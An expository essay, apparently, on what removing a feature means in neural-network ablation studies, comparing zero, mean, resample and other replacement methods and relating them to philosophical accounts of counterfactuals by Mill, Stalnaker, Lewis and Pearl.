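# What It Means to Remove a Feature When Explaining a Neural Network

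## Why removing a part means replacing its value

Ablation is a method for explaining neural networks. A researcher removes one part of a network or its input, runs the network again, and takes the change in the output as a measure of what that part contributed. Two fields rely on it heavily. In feature attribution, researchers remove parts of the input, such as a loan applicant's age, a patch of pixels or a word. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) counted 26 explanation methods that work by removing inputs. In mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, they remove parts of the network itself.

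A network has no state in which a part is simply absent. It is a function with a fixed number of arguments, and a function of age, income and debt can't be evaluated without a number for age. The same is true inside the network. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) points out that a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, has no null value for a component's output. An experimenter who ablates a component therefore has to put something in its place. "The network without feature A" means the network with something else where A was, chosen by the experimenter. Two researchers who choose differently can get different answers about the same part of the same network without either having made a mistake.

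Philosophers have long argued over the similar question of what would have happened if some event had not occurred, and what we should imagine in its place.

### The parts of a network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be one row from a table of loan applications, with one number per column, or an image, with one or more numbers per pixel. These numbers pass through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The intermediate numbers are called activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, while the activations differ from one input to the next. Nearly all ablation changes inputs or activations and leaves the weights alone.

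A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the description of the model's interior that most later work uses. Each token position has a residual stream, a long list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 small, the model used in many of the experiments below) that starts out encoding the token. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of its starting values and everything the earlier layers have added.

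Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers, or MLPs. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head moves information between positions by reading from the stream at one token and adding to the stream at a later one. An MLP works on one position at a time. A last step converts the final sum at each position into logits.

Setting a head's output to zero replaces its value, but in this additive design it seems to deserve the name "removal" more than any other operation does. The output is a term in a sum, so setting it to zero gives the same sum as if the head had never been built.

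The trouble lies downstream. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, observe that later components might depend on a head's average output as a constant offset, since training adjusted them with that offset in place. Take the head's term away and the offset goes too, along with whatever the head was contributing about this particular input. They found zero ablation noisy in practice and suspected this was why. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the point more bluntly: there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. (Its main experiments use zero all the same, with a second run under mean ablation as a check.)

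In ordinary machine learning, a "feature" is an input variable, such as a column in a table. In mechanistic interpretability, the word refers to something inside the network. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes it as an interpretable property that the network encodes, formally a direction in the space of its activations, such as a curve detector in a vision model, which responds to images that contain a curve. The problem of replacement arises for both, so "feature" here covers input variables as well as internal quantities like a neuron, a direction or an attention head's output.

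### Eight ways to remove a feature

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) write A(x) for the value that component A takes when the model runs on input x. An ablation runs the model on x with A set to some other value *a*. Everything computed before A keeps its value, and everything that depends on A is recomputed. Most of the methods below differ only in how they choose *a*.

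| Way of removing | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | The feature's value becomes 0 | The weights, the rest of the input, and every value that does not depend on the feature |
| Mean ablation | The value becomes its average over a chosen set of inputs | The same, plus the feature's typical level |
| Resample ablation | The value becomes the one the feature takes on another input, drawn at random | The same as for zero; over many draws, also the feature's usual spread of values |
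| Paired-input ablation | The value becomes the one the feature takes on a matched input that differs only in the relevant respect | The same as for zero, plus whatever the two inputs have in common |
| Gaussian noise | The experimenter adds random noise to the value | The same as for zero, plus a blurred trace of the original value |
| Optimal ablation | The value becomes the constant that harms the output least on average | The same as for zero |
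| Conditional replacement | The value becomes one drawn from those that usually accompany the features left in place | The weights, the remaining features, and their usual relation to the missing one |
| Retraining | A new network learns the task without the feature | The training procedure and the other features; the weights do not stay fixed |

The first two rows differ in how much of the output they delete. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its mean over a reference set and the deviation from that mean on the current input. Zero ablation deletes both terms, while mean ablation deletes only the deviation. The paper uses zero ablation because it tests whether benchmark scores hold up when a head is lost completely, and it acknowledges that the result does not faithfully estimate the head's effect when the model runs normally.

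Li and Janson sort the methods by whether the replacement carries any information about the current input. Replacing a value with zero, the mean, a random resample or the optimal constant is *total* ablation, because the replacement carries none. Noise and paired inputs give only *partial* ablation. A value from a matched sentence still reflects the structure that the two sentences share, and later components may use that structure. Li and Janson count this as a weakness, but keeping the grammar is useful to a researcher who wants to know only what a head contributes about names.

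Covert and colleagues similarly require that, when inputs are removed, the output depend only on the features left in place. Blurring part of an image doesn't meet this requirement, because large smooth objects such as mountains remain visible after the blur. Retraining the network without the feature does meet it, but the predictions then come from a different network. They show how well the task can be done without the feature and may reveal little about how the original network used it.

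Papers do not use the names of these methods consistently. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses "resample ablation" for values taken from a paired input, while Li and Janson use it for an independent random draw. "Gaussian" can mean either adding noise to the original value or replacing that value with a random draw that has the same mean and spread, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does on heads of GPT-2 small. Each method also involves smaller choices. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the means come from 96 prompts, pooled over every token position. The resampled value is one slice of activation from the same pool, drawn once per head and reused in all the runs being compared, so that chance differences between draws are not mistaken for an effect.

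### One unit, five answers

These methods can give very different results, as a toy example shows. Suppose a unit inside a network receives two numbers, a and b, and outputs (a − b)². In normal use, the pair (a, b) is (4, 4) half the time and (6, 6) the other half, so the output is always 0. Now suppose a researcher removes a when the current input produces (6, 6).

Zero ablation gives (0 − 6)² = 36. The mean of a is 5, so mean ablation gives (5 − 6)² = 1. Random resampling replaces a with 4 or 6 with equal probability, so the output is 4 or 0, with an average of 2. Taking a from the paired input (4, 4) gives (4 − 6)² = 4. Conditional replacement gives 0 because a is always 6 when b is 6, so the replacement is the same as the original value.

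None of these is a miscalculation. They answer different questions.

The 36 is the unit's output when the line carrying a goes dead, assuming a dead line carries 0. The result depends heavily on that assumption. If we add 100 to every value, the normal pairs become (104, 104) and (106, 106). The unit behaves just as before in normal use, and four of the five answers stay the same, but zero ablation now gives 106², or 11,236.

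The 1 is the effect of fixing a at its typical level, 5, so that it no longer varies with the input, even though no input ever makes a equal 5. The 2 is the average effect of drawing a from its ordinary values independently of the current input, and half of the draws change nothing. The 4 is the effect of giving a the value it would have in the other case while leaving b as it is now. The 0 means that a adds no information once b is known.

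The remaining rows of the table follow the same pattern. The least harmful constant is 5, the same as the mean, but only because the example is symmetrical. Added noise gives an average output equal to the variance of the noise, so the experimenter sets the answer by choosing that variance. A new unit trained on b alone would learn to always output 0.

Which number to use depends on the purpose. An engineer deciding whether to stop collecting a should use the 0, since b already supplies everything a does. Someone asking whether the unit's arithmetic uses a would be badly misled by the 0, because the unit does use a, to detect disagreement with b. But a and b always agree in normal use, so the nonzero answers above, which come from the pairs (0, 6), (5, 6) and (4, 6), reflect disagreement that the ablation itself created.

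Gaps of this kind also occur in real networks. Oskin trained a model with the GPT-2 small architecture and traced the components responsible for individual predictions. He then kept only those components and replaced all the others. The prediction stayed the same in 33 percent of cases when he replaced the others with zeros, 5 percent with means, and 3 percent with resampled values. His explanation is that most of what the components add at a position works against the predicted token, so zeroing the rest removes that opposition and makes the few that remain look more sufficient than they are. The results varied much less when he replaced only the traced components, with the prediction changing in 81, 74 and 75 percent of cases under the three replacements. The choice of replacement therefore does not always change the result much, and in this model it mattered most when nearly everything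 was replaced.

### Mill's method of difference

Covert and colleagues trace the reasoning behind removal to the method of difference, which the philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in the nineteenth century. The method compares a case in which a phenomenon occurs with one in which it does not. If the two differ in only one circumstance, and that circumstance is present only where the phenomenon occurs, then it is the cause, the effect, or an indispensable part of the cause. Mill's example was a man shot through the heart. We know that the gunshot killed him because he was full of life a moment earlier and only the wound had changed.

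A neural network suits Mill's method of difference better, in one respect, than the cases he had in mind. A researcher can run the same input through the same weights twice and change only one number between runs, which is a closer match than a chemist can get between two experiments.

But Mill worried that an effect may come from the means used to make a change rather than from the change itself. In an ablation, the means is the replacement value, and the 36 in the example above comes more from inserting a 0 than from removing a 6. Mill thought further experiments could usually settle such doubts. For ablation, that would mean trying several replacement values and seeing which results persist across them.

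Mill also worried about causes that nobody can take away. No one has ever observed a body with no heat at all, so no one can compare a body with heat to the same body without it. An experimenter can only raise or lower the heat and watch what varies with it, and Mill made this a separate method. Likewise, a feature's value can be 6 or 5 or 0, but it cannot be missing. An ablation looks like the method of difference, but it is strictly an experiment in variation, in which the experimenter changes the feature's value and reports the result as a removal.

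### The indirect object task

Many experiments on internal components use one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", and the right continuation is "John". Two names appear, one is repeated as the giver, and the model has to produce the other.

Wang and colleagues studied the task in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3 percent of the time. Their main measure is the logit difference, which is the correct name's score minus the repeated name's score. It averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one. The correct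 name's probability averaged only 49 percent because other words could also follow.

The task appeals to researchers because a simple procedure solves it: find the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that together carry out most of this procedure. Some of these, which they called name mover heads, perform the last step by attending to the remaining name and copying it to the end of the sentence.

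Suppose a researcher ablates one of those heads on the prompt about Mary and John. If the researcher replaces the head's output with zero, the head adds nothing. If they use the mean over many such prompts, the output still indicates roughly that a name comes next, but it favours no particular name. This is because, as Wang and colleagues explain, averaging removes what varies across the reference set and preserves what is constant. If they use a random resample, the output promotes a name from some unrelated sentence.

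The reference set matters as much as the operation. One name occurs twice in every IOI prompt, so an average over IOI prompts still carries the information that a name is repeated, which some of the other heads detect. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, like "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave the apple to". They also averaged within each template, so that a given position always had the same grammatical role. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the reference distribution, the replacement value and the measure of output among the choices that affect ablation results but that researchers often leave implicit.

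Each of these choices describes a counterfactual, a situation that differs from the actual one in some stated way. Covert and colleagues use the example of asking whether a driver who died in a crash on the way home would have lived if he had taken another route. Ablation is what psychologists call a *subtractive* counterfactual, one that deletes something. Deleting a fact does not specify what replaces it. If the driver had not taken that road, he might have taken the motorway, left an hour later, or stayed at the office, and his chances of surviving differ in each case.

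Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that when people mentally undo an unhappy event, they tend to replace whatever was surprising with something more ordinary. Covert and colleagues see this as some support for conditional replacement, which also favours values that fit with the remaining features. The support is modest, because a habit of imagination only shows which alternatives come easily to mind. The researcher studying the name mover head still has to choose between setting its output to zero, using its average output, and using its output from a prompt with a different name. The head fails to copy "John" in all three cases, so the phrase "if the head had not copied John" doesn't settle the choice.

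## Which alternative world counts as closest

One answer from philosophy is to imagine the situation most like the actual one except that the head does not copy "John", and ask what the model would output there. Philosophers call a complete way things might have been a *possible world*. On the account that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed in the late 1960s and the 1970s, a counterfactual is a claim about the possible worlds most similar to ours. Similarity helps much more in deciding where an ablation should intervene than in deciding what value to put there, so it doesn't resolve researchers' disagreement about which replacement value to use.

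### Selected worlds and nested spheres

*A Theory of Conditionals* (Stalnaker, 1968) starts from how people decide whether to believe an "if" sentence. They add the if-clause to their beliefs, change whatever else they must to avoid contradicting themselves, and then see whether they believe the rest of the sentence. To define when the sentence is true, Stalnaker replaced the adjusted beliefs with a possible world. A *selection function* f takes an if-clause A and the actual world w, and returns a single world, f(A, w). "If A, then B" is true in w when B is true in f(A, w), and false otherwise.

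The function must meet four conditions. A must be true in the world it selects for A. It may select the "absurd world", where even contradictions are true, only if A is impossible. If A is true in the actual world, it must select the actual world. And if B is true in the world it selects for A, and A is true in the world it selects for B, the two worlds must be the same. These conditions order the selected worlds, with the actual world first, but many orders satisfy them. Stalnaker left the choice between orders to pragmatics, meaning the context and purposes of the people talking.

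On this account, adding to an if-clause can turn a true conditional into a false one. A match would light if someone struck it, but not if someone soaked it overnight and then struck it, because the closest world where it is soaked and struck is different from the closest world where it is struck. For the same reason, we can't infer the effect of ablating two heads together from the effect of ablating one.

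In his 1973 book *Counterfactuals*, Lewis arranges worlds in nested spheres around the actual one, with more similar worlds in smaller spheres. "If A, then C" is true when some sphere contains at least one world where A is true, and C is true in every world in that sphere where A is true. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, states the condition without spheres, requiring that some world where A and C are both true be more similar to ours than any world where A is true and C is false.

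According to *Ordering Semantics*, Lewis and Stalnaker both require that any two worlds be comparable for closeness, but Lewis allows ties and Stalnaker does not. Suppose a coin stays in someone's pocket, and a toss landing heads would be exactly as close to actuality as a toss landing tails. For Lewis, it is false that the coin would have landed heads if tossed and also false that it would have landed tails, whereas Stalnaker's function has to pick one of the two outcomes as closest.

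Random resampling resembles a tie among many worlds, since any output the head produces on another prompt is as good a replacement as any other. Researchers average the results, which neither philosopher's truth condition does. If the model still answers "John" after 70 of 100 draws, the average effect is well defined. But if the 100 worlds tie for closest, Lewis would reject as false both the claim that the model would still have answered "John" and the claim that it wouldn't have.

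In a 1973 paper, Lewis also used counterfactuals to define causation. An event E depends on an event C if E would not have occurred without C, and C causes E if a chain of such dependences runs from C to E. In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2004) explains that he needed the chain because people usually treat causation as transitive, while dependence sometimes isn't. By then he thought that dependence was enough for causation but not necessary, partly because an event may not depend on its cause if a backup would have produced it anyway. An ablation tests for dependence by checking whether the output would have been different without the component.

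### Nixon and the button

Kit Fine raised the best-known objection to Lewis's account in a 1975 review, which Lewis quotes. Most people would accept that if Richard Nixon had pressed the button, a nuclear holocaust would have followed. But since no holocaust happened, a world where he presses the button and some fault stops the missiles looks far more like ours than a world where they launch. Lewis's account therefore seems to make the counterfactual false.

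Lewis replied that the kind of similarity used to evaluate counterfactuals need not match our offhand judgments of similarity. To find out which kind is used, he assumed deterministic laws and a button that works perfectly, and compared several worlds in which Nixon presses it.

In one of them, history matches ours exactly until just before Nixon presses the button. Then a few extra neurons fire in his brain, violating our laws of nature. Lewis calls this a small *miracle*. Nixon presses the button, events follow our laws from then on, and a nuclear holocaust results. The counterfactual should be about this world, so this world has to count as closer to ours than the other candidates.

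One rival world contains no miracles, but under deterministic laws its different present requires a different past, all the way back. Another has a second small miracle, which makes the signal vanish in the wire. This prevents the nuclear holocaust but leaves Nixon's fingerprints on the button, the click on tape and less gin in his bottle. The last rival erases those traces too, so its future matches ours perfectly, but this takes a vast number of miracles of many kinds because each kind of trace needs its own.

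The following ranking gives the right winner, in decreasing order of importance:

1. Avoid big, widespread and varied violations of law.
2. Maximise the region of space and time that matches the actual world perfectly.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters that people care about greatly.

Ranking approximate similarity low resolves Fine's objection. If a second miracle made the signal vanish, the world would afterwards be only roughly like ours, and that similarity counts for too little to justify the extra miracle.

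An ablation follows this recipe almost exactly. Every value computed before the ablated component matches the original run. The experimenter then breaks the network's rules at that component, and the network computes everything downstream by its usual rules. The ranking favors this design over one that also patches later components to keep the output roughly the same. It also makes replacing one head a much smaller departure than replacing nearly everything, which Oskin did in the runs where zeros, means and resampled values gave the most different results.

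It gives much less guidance about which value to choose. Suppose the actual value is 6. Setting it to 5, 0 or 100 requires one local violation at the same place and leaves the same upstream values untouched. If approximate similarity counts for nothing, the three worlds are equally close unless one leaves more of the later values exactly as they were. This can happen where units output zero for every negative input, and the ranking then favours the replacement with the least effect. If approximate similarity counts for a little, the world with 5 is closer than those with 0 or 100, but a world with 5.99 is closer still.

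Any ranking for a network is also hard to justify. Lewis started from counterfactuals he took to be true and looked for a similarity relation that would make them true. He insisted that this was the right order, and he did not claim that the resulting ranking was intuitive. People have firm opinions about Nixon's button but none about what GPT-2 small would output with one of its heads silenced, so there are no accepted counterfactuals to test the ranking against.

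### Backtracking and context

The ranking excludes most *backtracking*, where we suppose that the past was different to make sense of a different present. Lewis borrows an example from P. B. Downing. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But we could also backtrack and reason that Jim is too proud to ask after such a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help.

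Lewis accepts that the backtracking answer can be right temporarily, in a context that favors it. Counterfactuals are vague, and context settles which facts we hold fixed. If Caesar had commanded in Korea, he might have used the atom bomb or he might have used catapults, depending on whether we hold fixed the weapons of the war or Caesar's knowledge. For causal questions, Lewis wants us to hold history fixed, even if that requires a miracle. Otherwise we could reason that if a barometer had not fallen, the air pressure would not have been low, and so there would have been no storm. We would then have to count the barometer's fall as a cause of the storm.

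*Counterfactuals and temporal direction* discusses a simpler answer to Fine, which is to ban miracles from the closest worlds. If the button works properly and no miracle stops the signal, the holocaust follows. But the ban brings back unlimited backtracking. Lewis cites Jonathan Bennett's observation that this would make counterfactuals useless, since we know far too little to work out which are true.

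This practical complaint is weaker for neural networks. The lawful way to get a different output from a head is to change the prompt, and a researcher can run the new prompt and read off every value in the network. But the new prompt also changes many other components, so the run no longer isolates the head's effect.

Adam Elga, in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence*, argues that the ranking also fails, in many ordinary cases, to keep the past independent of the present. Lewis believed that only an enormous miracle could join a different past to our exact future. Elga's counterexamples are irreversible processes, such as frying an egg. These processes leave matter in such a delicate microscopic arrangement that one tiny change, traced backwards under the laws of physics, can lead to a past in which nobody fried the egg.

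This objection doesn't apply to ablation, because a network computes in one direction and the experimenter keeps the upstream values fixed by design. Lewis had considered an analysis of counterfactuals that stipulates a fixed past in much the same way. He thought it worked well for ordinary suppositions about a particular time, but rejected it as a general theory for two reasons that don't matter for a single run of a network: it couldn't handle "if kangaroos had no tails", which concerns no particular time, and it ruled out time travel in advance.

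Lewis was unsure whether approximate similarity should count for little or for nothing, because published cases pointed both ways. In one, from Pavel Tichý, a man always wears his hat when it rains and decides at random when it doesn't. It is raining, and he has his hat on. It does not seem true that he would still be wearing it if the weather were dry, although that would make the world more like ours. In another, from Sidney Morgenbesser, someone turns down a bet on a coin that then lands heads. It does seem true that he would have won if he had bet on heads, so we hold the result of the toss fixed. The usual rule for ablation is to recompute whatever depends on the changed feature and leave the rest alone. This rule gets both cases right, because the hat depends on the weather while the toss doesn't depend on the bet.

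### What happens instead

The ranking's weakness over replacement values closely parallels a problem in the philosophy of events. Socrates died from drinking hemlock. The closest world in which that exact event doesn't occur may be one where he drinks a drop less and still dies. Taken literally, the nearest-world test would then imply that drinking the hemlock did not cause his death.

Lewis wrote that when someone asks us to suppose that an event did not occur, we imagine it "completely and cleanly excised from history, leaving behind no fragment or approximation of itself", rather than looking for the very closest world, where it barely fails to occur.

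The problem is worse for the features of a network, because many of them take continuous values. If a feature's value is 6, there is no closest alternative, because for any other value, such as 5.99, another is closer. In a network whose output varies smoothly, a small enough change to any such feature leaves the output almost the same. On the nearest-world reading, then, "if this feature had not had its actual value, the output would have been much the same" is true of every such feature, so researchers must mean something else by removing a feature.

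Neil McDonnell, in *The Non-occurrence of Events*, examines what it means to excise an event cleanly. Suppose Suzy throws a heavy red ball and breaks a bottle. If any change to the throw counts as its absence, then a world where she throws a green ball qualifies, and the bottle still breaks there. Requiring every aspect of the effect to disappear is too strict, because without the throw there is still glass of the same colour. McDonnell tries the four combinations of standards and finds that the only one that gives the right answer is to remove the cause completely and look for some change in the effect.

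Ablation studies already work much like this. Researchers remove a head's whole output and count any shift in the logit difference, even a partial one. Every event has some tiny gravitational influence on what comes later, so McDonnell counts only changes in the features of the effect that matter in the context. In an ablation, researchers similarly restrict which changes count when they choose the output measure.

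Excision has its own problem, which L. A. Paul and Ned Hall raised in 2013. If cutting Suzy's throw out of history leaves a void where she was standing, the void would disturb everything around it, and the throw would seem to have caused effects that it never had. McDonnell repairs this by excising only the essential features of the event, so that Suzy is still there but doesn't throw. What she does instead depends on the context. He concedes that this fits badly with Lewis's 1979 ranking, which on his reading would favour a slightly different throw.

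Others prefer to state the alternative openly. On *contrastive* accounts of causation, a claim that C caused E is incomplete until we say what would have replaced C. Drinking hemlock rather than wine caused Socrates's death, but drinking hemlock rather than jumping off a tower did not. McDonnell objects that this only moves the problem, because we still have to decide which contrast is relevant. That's true, but readers can at least check a stated contrast.

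Lewis eventually proposed a different remedy, which is to consider a range of alterations to the actual event, rather than its absence, and see how the effect varies across them. C *influences* E if at least some of these alterations to C would have altered E. He compares this to finding out how a complicated machine is connected by wiggling one piece at a time and seeing what else wiggles. For a network, this would mean setting a feature to many values in turn and reporting the output for each. The explanation then depends much less on any single value, although someone still has to decide how wide the range should be.

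### How the removal methods compare

If later components rely on the head's average contribution, as Wang and colleagues suspected, zero ablation gives them an unusual input, even though it looks most like clean removal. Setting input features to zero often has the same problem. A zero in the age column describes a newborn, and a pixel with value zero may be black.

McDonnell's repair gives us a reason not to set a head's output to zero. If the essential thing about a name mover head is that it promotes "John", we should remove that effect and leave the rest of the head's usual output in place, which is roughly what mean ablation does.

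The mean has a different defect, which is that the feature may never take that value. If a column records home ownership as 0 or 1, its average might be 0.6, which no applicant has. Similarity orderings rank worlds, and an average of several worlds need not describe any of them. Lewis allows miracles, and a value with no ordinary origin is one, so this defect is less damaging than it sounds. Any replacement inside a network that differs from the original value conflicts with the input that normally determines the feature, but the mean may also be a value the network never produces.

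Paired-input ablation fits a contrastive reading better than a nearest-world reading, because it measures the effect of copying "John" rather than "Tom". The researcher changes "John" to "Tom" in the prompt, keeps everything else, and puts the head's output from that run into the original run. Changing one name can change the head's output a lot, and a much smaller change to the output might be enough to make the head stop favouring "John". The method also combines parts of two different runs, so the head promotes "Tom" even though the earlier layers have processed only "John". And "Alice", "Kate" and many other names are as close to "John" as "Tom" is, so the experimenter has to pick one, as Stalnaker's function does.

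Conditional replacement resembles backtracking in that both respect the usual connections between things. Take a loan applicant who is 60 and has worked for 35 years. An ordinary replacement might set her age to 25 and leave her with 35 years of work. Backtracking would start from the assumption that she is 25 and revise her work history to fit. Conditional replacement also avoids the absurd combination, but it works in the opposite direction. It keeps the 35 years of work, discards her age, and estimates it again from the rest, perhaps as 57. It doesn't assume that her age was different, and the estimate may be exactly 60. It therefore measures what her age adds to the other columns. The connections it relies on may also be only correlations, as with the barometer and the storm.

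Fine's objection partly applies to optimal ablation. The method replaces a component with the constant that harms the output least on average, so it selects the replacement by its outcome. In Nixon's case, similarity of outcome made the world where the signal vanishes seem close, and Lewis gave that kind of similarity little or no weight. The comparison isn't exact, because optimal ablation uses one constant for all inputs and so can't choose a separate value to hide the effect of removal on each input. Still, a low score means only that some constant can replace the component without much average harm. The output might have changed if the component had taken another of its ordinary values.

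### Nearest inputs in machine learning

Machine learning researchers use closeness more directly in *counterfactual explanations*, which tell people what change to an input would have changed a decision. An example is "if your income had been 60,000 dollars, you would have received the loan". To find such an explanation, researchers choose an outcome and search for the smallest change to the input that produces it, whereas in an ablation they choose the change and observe the outcome.

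Sandra Wachter and colleagues gave an influential early formulation in 2017. As Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, present it, the explanation for an input x is the alternative input x′ that minimises

ℓ(h(x′), y′) + C · θ(x′, x)

Here h is the model and y′ is the desired output. The term ℓ penalises missing that output, θ penalises distance from the original input, and C sets how much distance matters. The closest x′ can be strange, and is sometimes an *adversarial example*, an input with changes that are too slight for a person to notice but still alter the output. Later methods therefore also require x′ to be plausible, for instance by drawing it from the training data.

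Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, follow the philosophers more literally. Building on a modal logic from Liu and Lorini, they treat each possible input as a world and measure closeness by *Hamming distance*, the number of features on which two inputs differ. Their example is a classifier with three yes-or-no features. It outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ is 1, and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 0, 0) the output is 0, and changing x₁ leaves it at 0, but changing either x₂ or x₃ turns it to 1. Each of these two changes alters one feature, so they are equally close, and the closest-world explanation is that if x₂ or x₃ had been 1, the output would have been 1.

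This Lewis-style treatment of ties can take a lot of computation, because the list of closest worlds can grow exponentially or even be infinite. Ignatiev and colleagues propose a narrower explanation, which names some features to change and some to hold fixed, and guarantees a different output whatever values the other features take. In the example, changing x₃ is enough by itself, but changing x₂ works only if x₁ stays at 1. In experiments on tree ensembles and neural networks, such explanations were practical to compute and generally needed no more changes than those from popular methods that return a single point.

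The choice of distance measure can determine which alternative counts as closest. Suppose an applicant would get a loan by earning 20,000 dollars more, or by earning 2,000 more and owing 1,000 less. Under Hamming distance, the large raise is closer because it changes one feature instead of two. If distance is the total change in dollars, the pair of small changes is closer. Hamming distance better fits Lewis's concern for perfect match, since it depends on how many features stay exactly the same. Adding up dollars measures approximate similarity, which Lewis ranked last.

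In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) argue that choosing a similarity ordering involves value judgments, which designers often leave implicit. One of their examples asks whether Nora's failed application would have succeeded if she had not been Latina. To answer, a researcher might change the entry for race and keep everything else about her fixed. But if race is partly a matter of history and social position, it is unclear what "everything else" includes, or whether it is coherent to imagine Nora with a different race and an otherwise identical life. Different similarity orderings can give contradictory answers about the same decision.

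Kasirzadeh and Smart list ten kinds of assumption that designers should state openly, including what is lost by using a given notion of similarity and whether its criteria are socially justified. Their argument is strongest for social categories. The choice of distance still affects the answer for an attention head, but it usually reflects a research question rather than a moral view.

Kuhl and colleagues tested whether people learn more from close alternatives or plausible ones. They recruited 100 people online to feed imaginary aliens five kinds of plant over 12 rounds. The pack grew or shrank according to a hidden rule. Growth rose with the amount of one plant, but only if participants also fed the aliens one or two leaves of a second plant, or at least four of a third. After every two rounds, one group saw the closest choices that would have worked better, and the other saw better choices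 taken from the model's training data. After the researchers excluded careless participants, 40 people remained in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group.

The researchers expected the plausible examples to help more, but the group shown the closest examples ended with larger packs. The difference was significant in the last two rounds but not when averaged over the whole game. The groups also did not differ in how useful they found the explanations or in how well they could name the plants that mattered.

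The result has limited bearing on implausible replacement values. The full data set contained every possible combination of plants, in about 3.3 million rows including repeats. The researchers trained the model on a sample of 10,922 rows so that the closest examples would differ from the plausible ones. A closest example could therefore be implausible only in the sense that it was missing from the sample. No combination of plants was impossible in the way that a 25-year-old with 35 years of work experience would be.

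## Interventions and the value they leave open

A similarity ranking has to determine both what happens in place of the actual event and what else changes as a result. With a *structural equation model*, we can calculate what else changes, but we have to specify what happens instead. This suits ablation well because a trained network is already a structural equation model, so anyone who has the weights can do the calculation, though they still have to choose the replacement value.

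### One equation for each variable

Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, describe the standard causal model, which represents a situation with two kinds of variables. *Exogenous* variables get their values from factors outside the model. Each *endogenous* variable has one equation that gives its value in terms of the other variables. If the equation for X is X = U + Y, and U is 2 and Y is 3, then X is 5 whatever values the other variables take. Most of this work assumes that no variable depends on itself through a loop. The exogenous values then determine all the others, which we can calculate by solving the equations in order.

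The unit that outputs (a − b)² fits into a small model of this kind. Let U be whatever it is about the input that makes both numbers 4 or both numbers 6:

A = U
B = U
Y = (A − B)²

When U is 6, A and B are both 6 and Y is 0.

An *intervention* replaces one equation. To set A to 5, we replace A = U with A = 5, keep U at 6, and recompute. B doesn't depend on A, so it stays at 6, and Y becomes 1. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop this method, writes the operation as do(A = 5). Setting A to a value is different from observing that value. If we observe that A is 4, we can infer that U is 4, so Y must be 0. If we instead set A to 4 while U is 6, Y is 4.

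In *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, Pearl calls the deletion a "mini-surgery" and identifies it with Lewis's small miracle. He measures a world's distance from ours by how many equations we would have to break to reach it, not by how different it looks, so we can't use this measure to choose between replacement values either.

### A network comes with its equations

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats a neural network as a causal model whose equations are already known. Each neuron is a variable, and its equation consists of its weights and its activation function. The experimenter sets the input variables. In economics or medicine, researchers have to work out the equations from data, and they often disagree about them. Researchers can also measure and change any quantity in a network exactly, which they can't do with the weather or an economy.

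Once a researcher has chosen a value for a feature, running the rest of the network gives the only result consistent with the remaining equations, so no similarity ranking is needed.

Describing feature removal as an intervention doesn't determine which value the feature should be set to. A tutorial from the Stanford AI Lab uses Pearl's notation for interventions and notes that the nature of these interventions is "left wide open". It equates deleting a feature with setting it to 0, without justifying that value.

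### "Not 6" is not a value

Suppose A could be 0, 4, 5 or 6. "If A had not been 6" means "if A had been 0 or 4 or 5", which is a *disjunction*, a statement that joins options with "or". Pearl's operator needs a single value for each variable it sets. The equations must have exactly one solution after the surgery, and "0 or 4 or 5" doesn't give one. Lewis's account can assign a truth value to any such sentence, provided someone supplies the ranking.

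Philosophers have tried to extend the operator to claims such as "if A had not been 6, Y would have been more than 3." With B at 6, Y is 36 if A is set to 0, 4 if A is set to 4, and 1 if A is set to 5.

Briggs (2012), in *Interventionist counterfactuals*, requires the result to hold under every intervention that makes the if-clause true. That makes the claim about Y false, because 5 gives 1. This strict rule fits much ordinary speech. In *Unspecific antecedents*, Schwarz imagines someone saying on a hot summer day that if it had rained or snowed, the match would have been cancelled. We naturally conclude that snow would have stopped the match. Lewis's account doesn't support that conclusion, because rain is so much more likely in summer that the closest worlds may contain no snow. But in ablation, Briggs's rule makes nearly every interesting claim false, because the result must also hold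 under the tiny changes that caused trouble for the nearest-world reading.

Halpern and Pass use the opposite rule for causal models, under which one suitable value is enough to make the claim true. The claim about Y is true under this rule, because 0 gives 36. They admit that their definition looks somewhat ad hoc, and it has odd results. Suppose X copies an outside variable and Y copies X. Each variable can be 0, 1 or 2, and all three variables are 0. Then "if X were not 0, Y would be 1" and "if X were not 0, Y would be 2" are both true.

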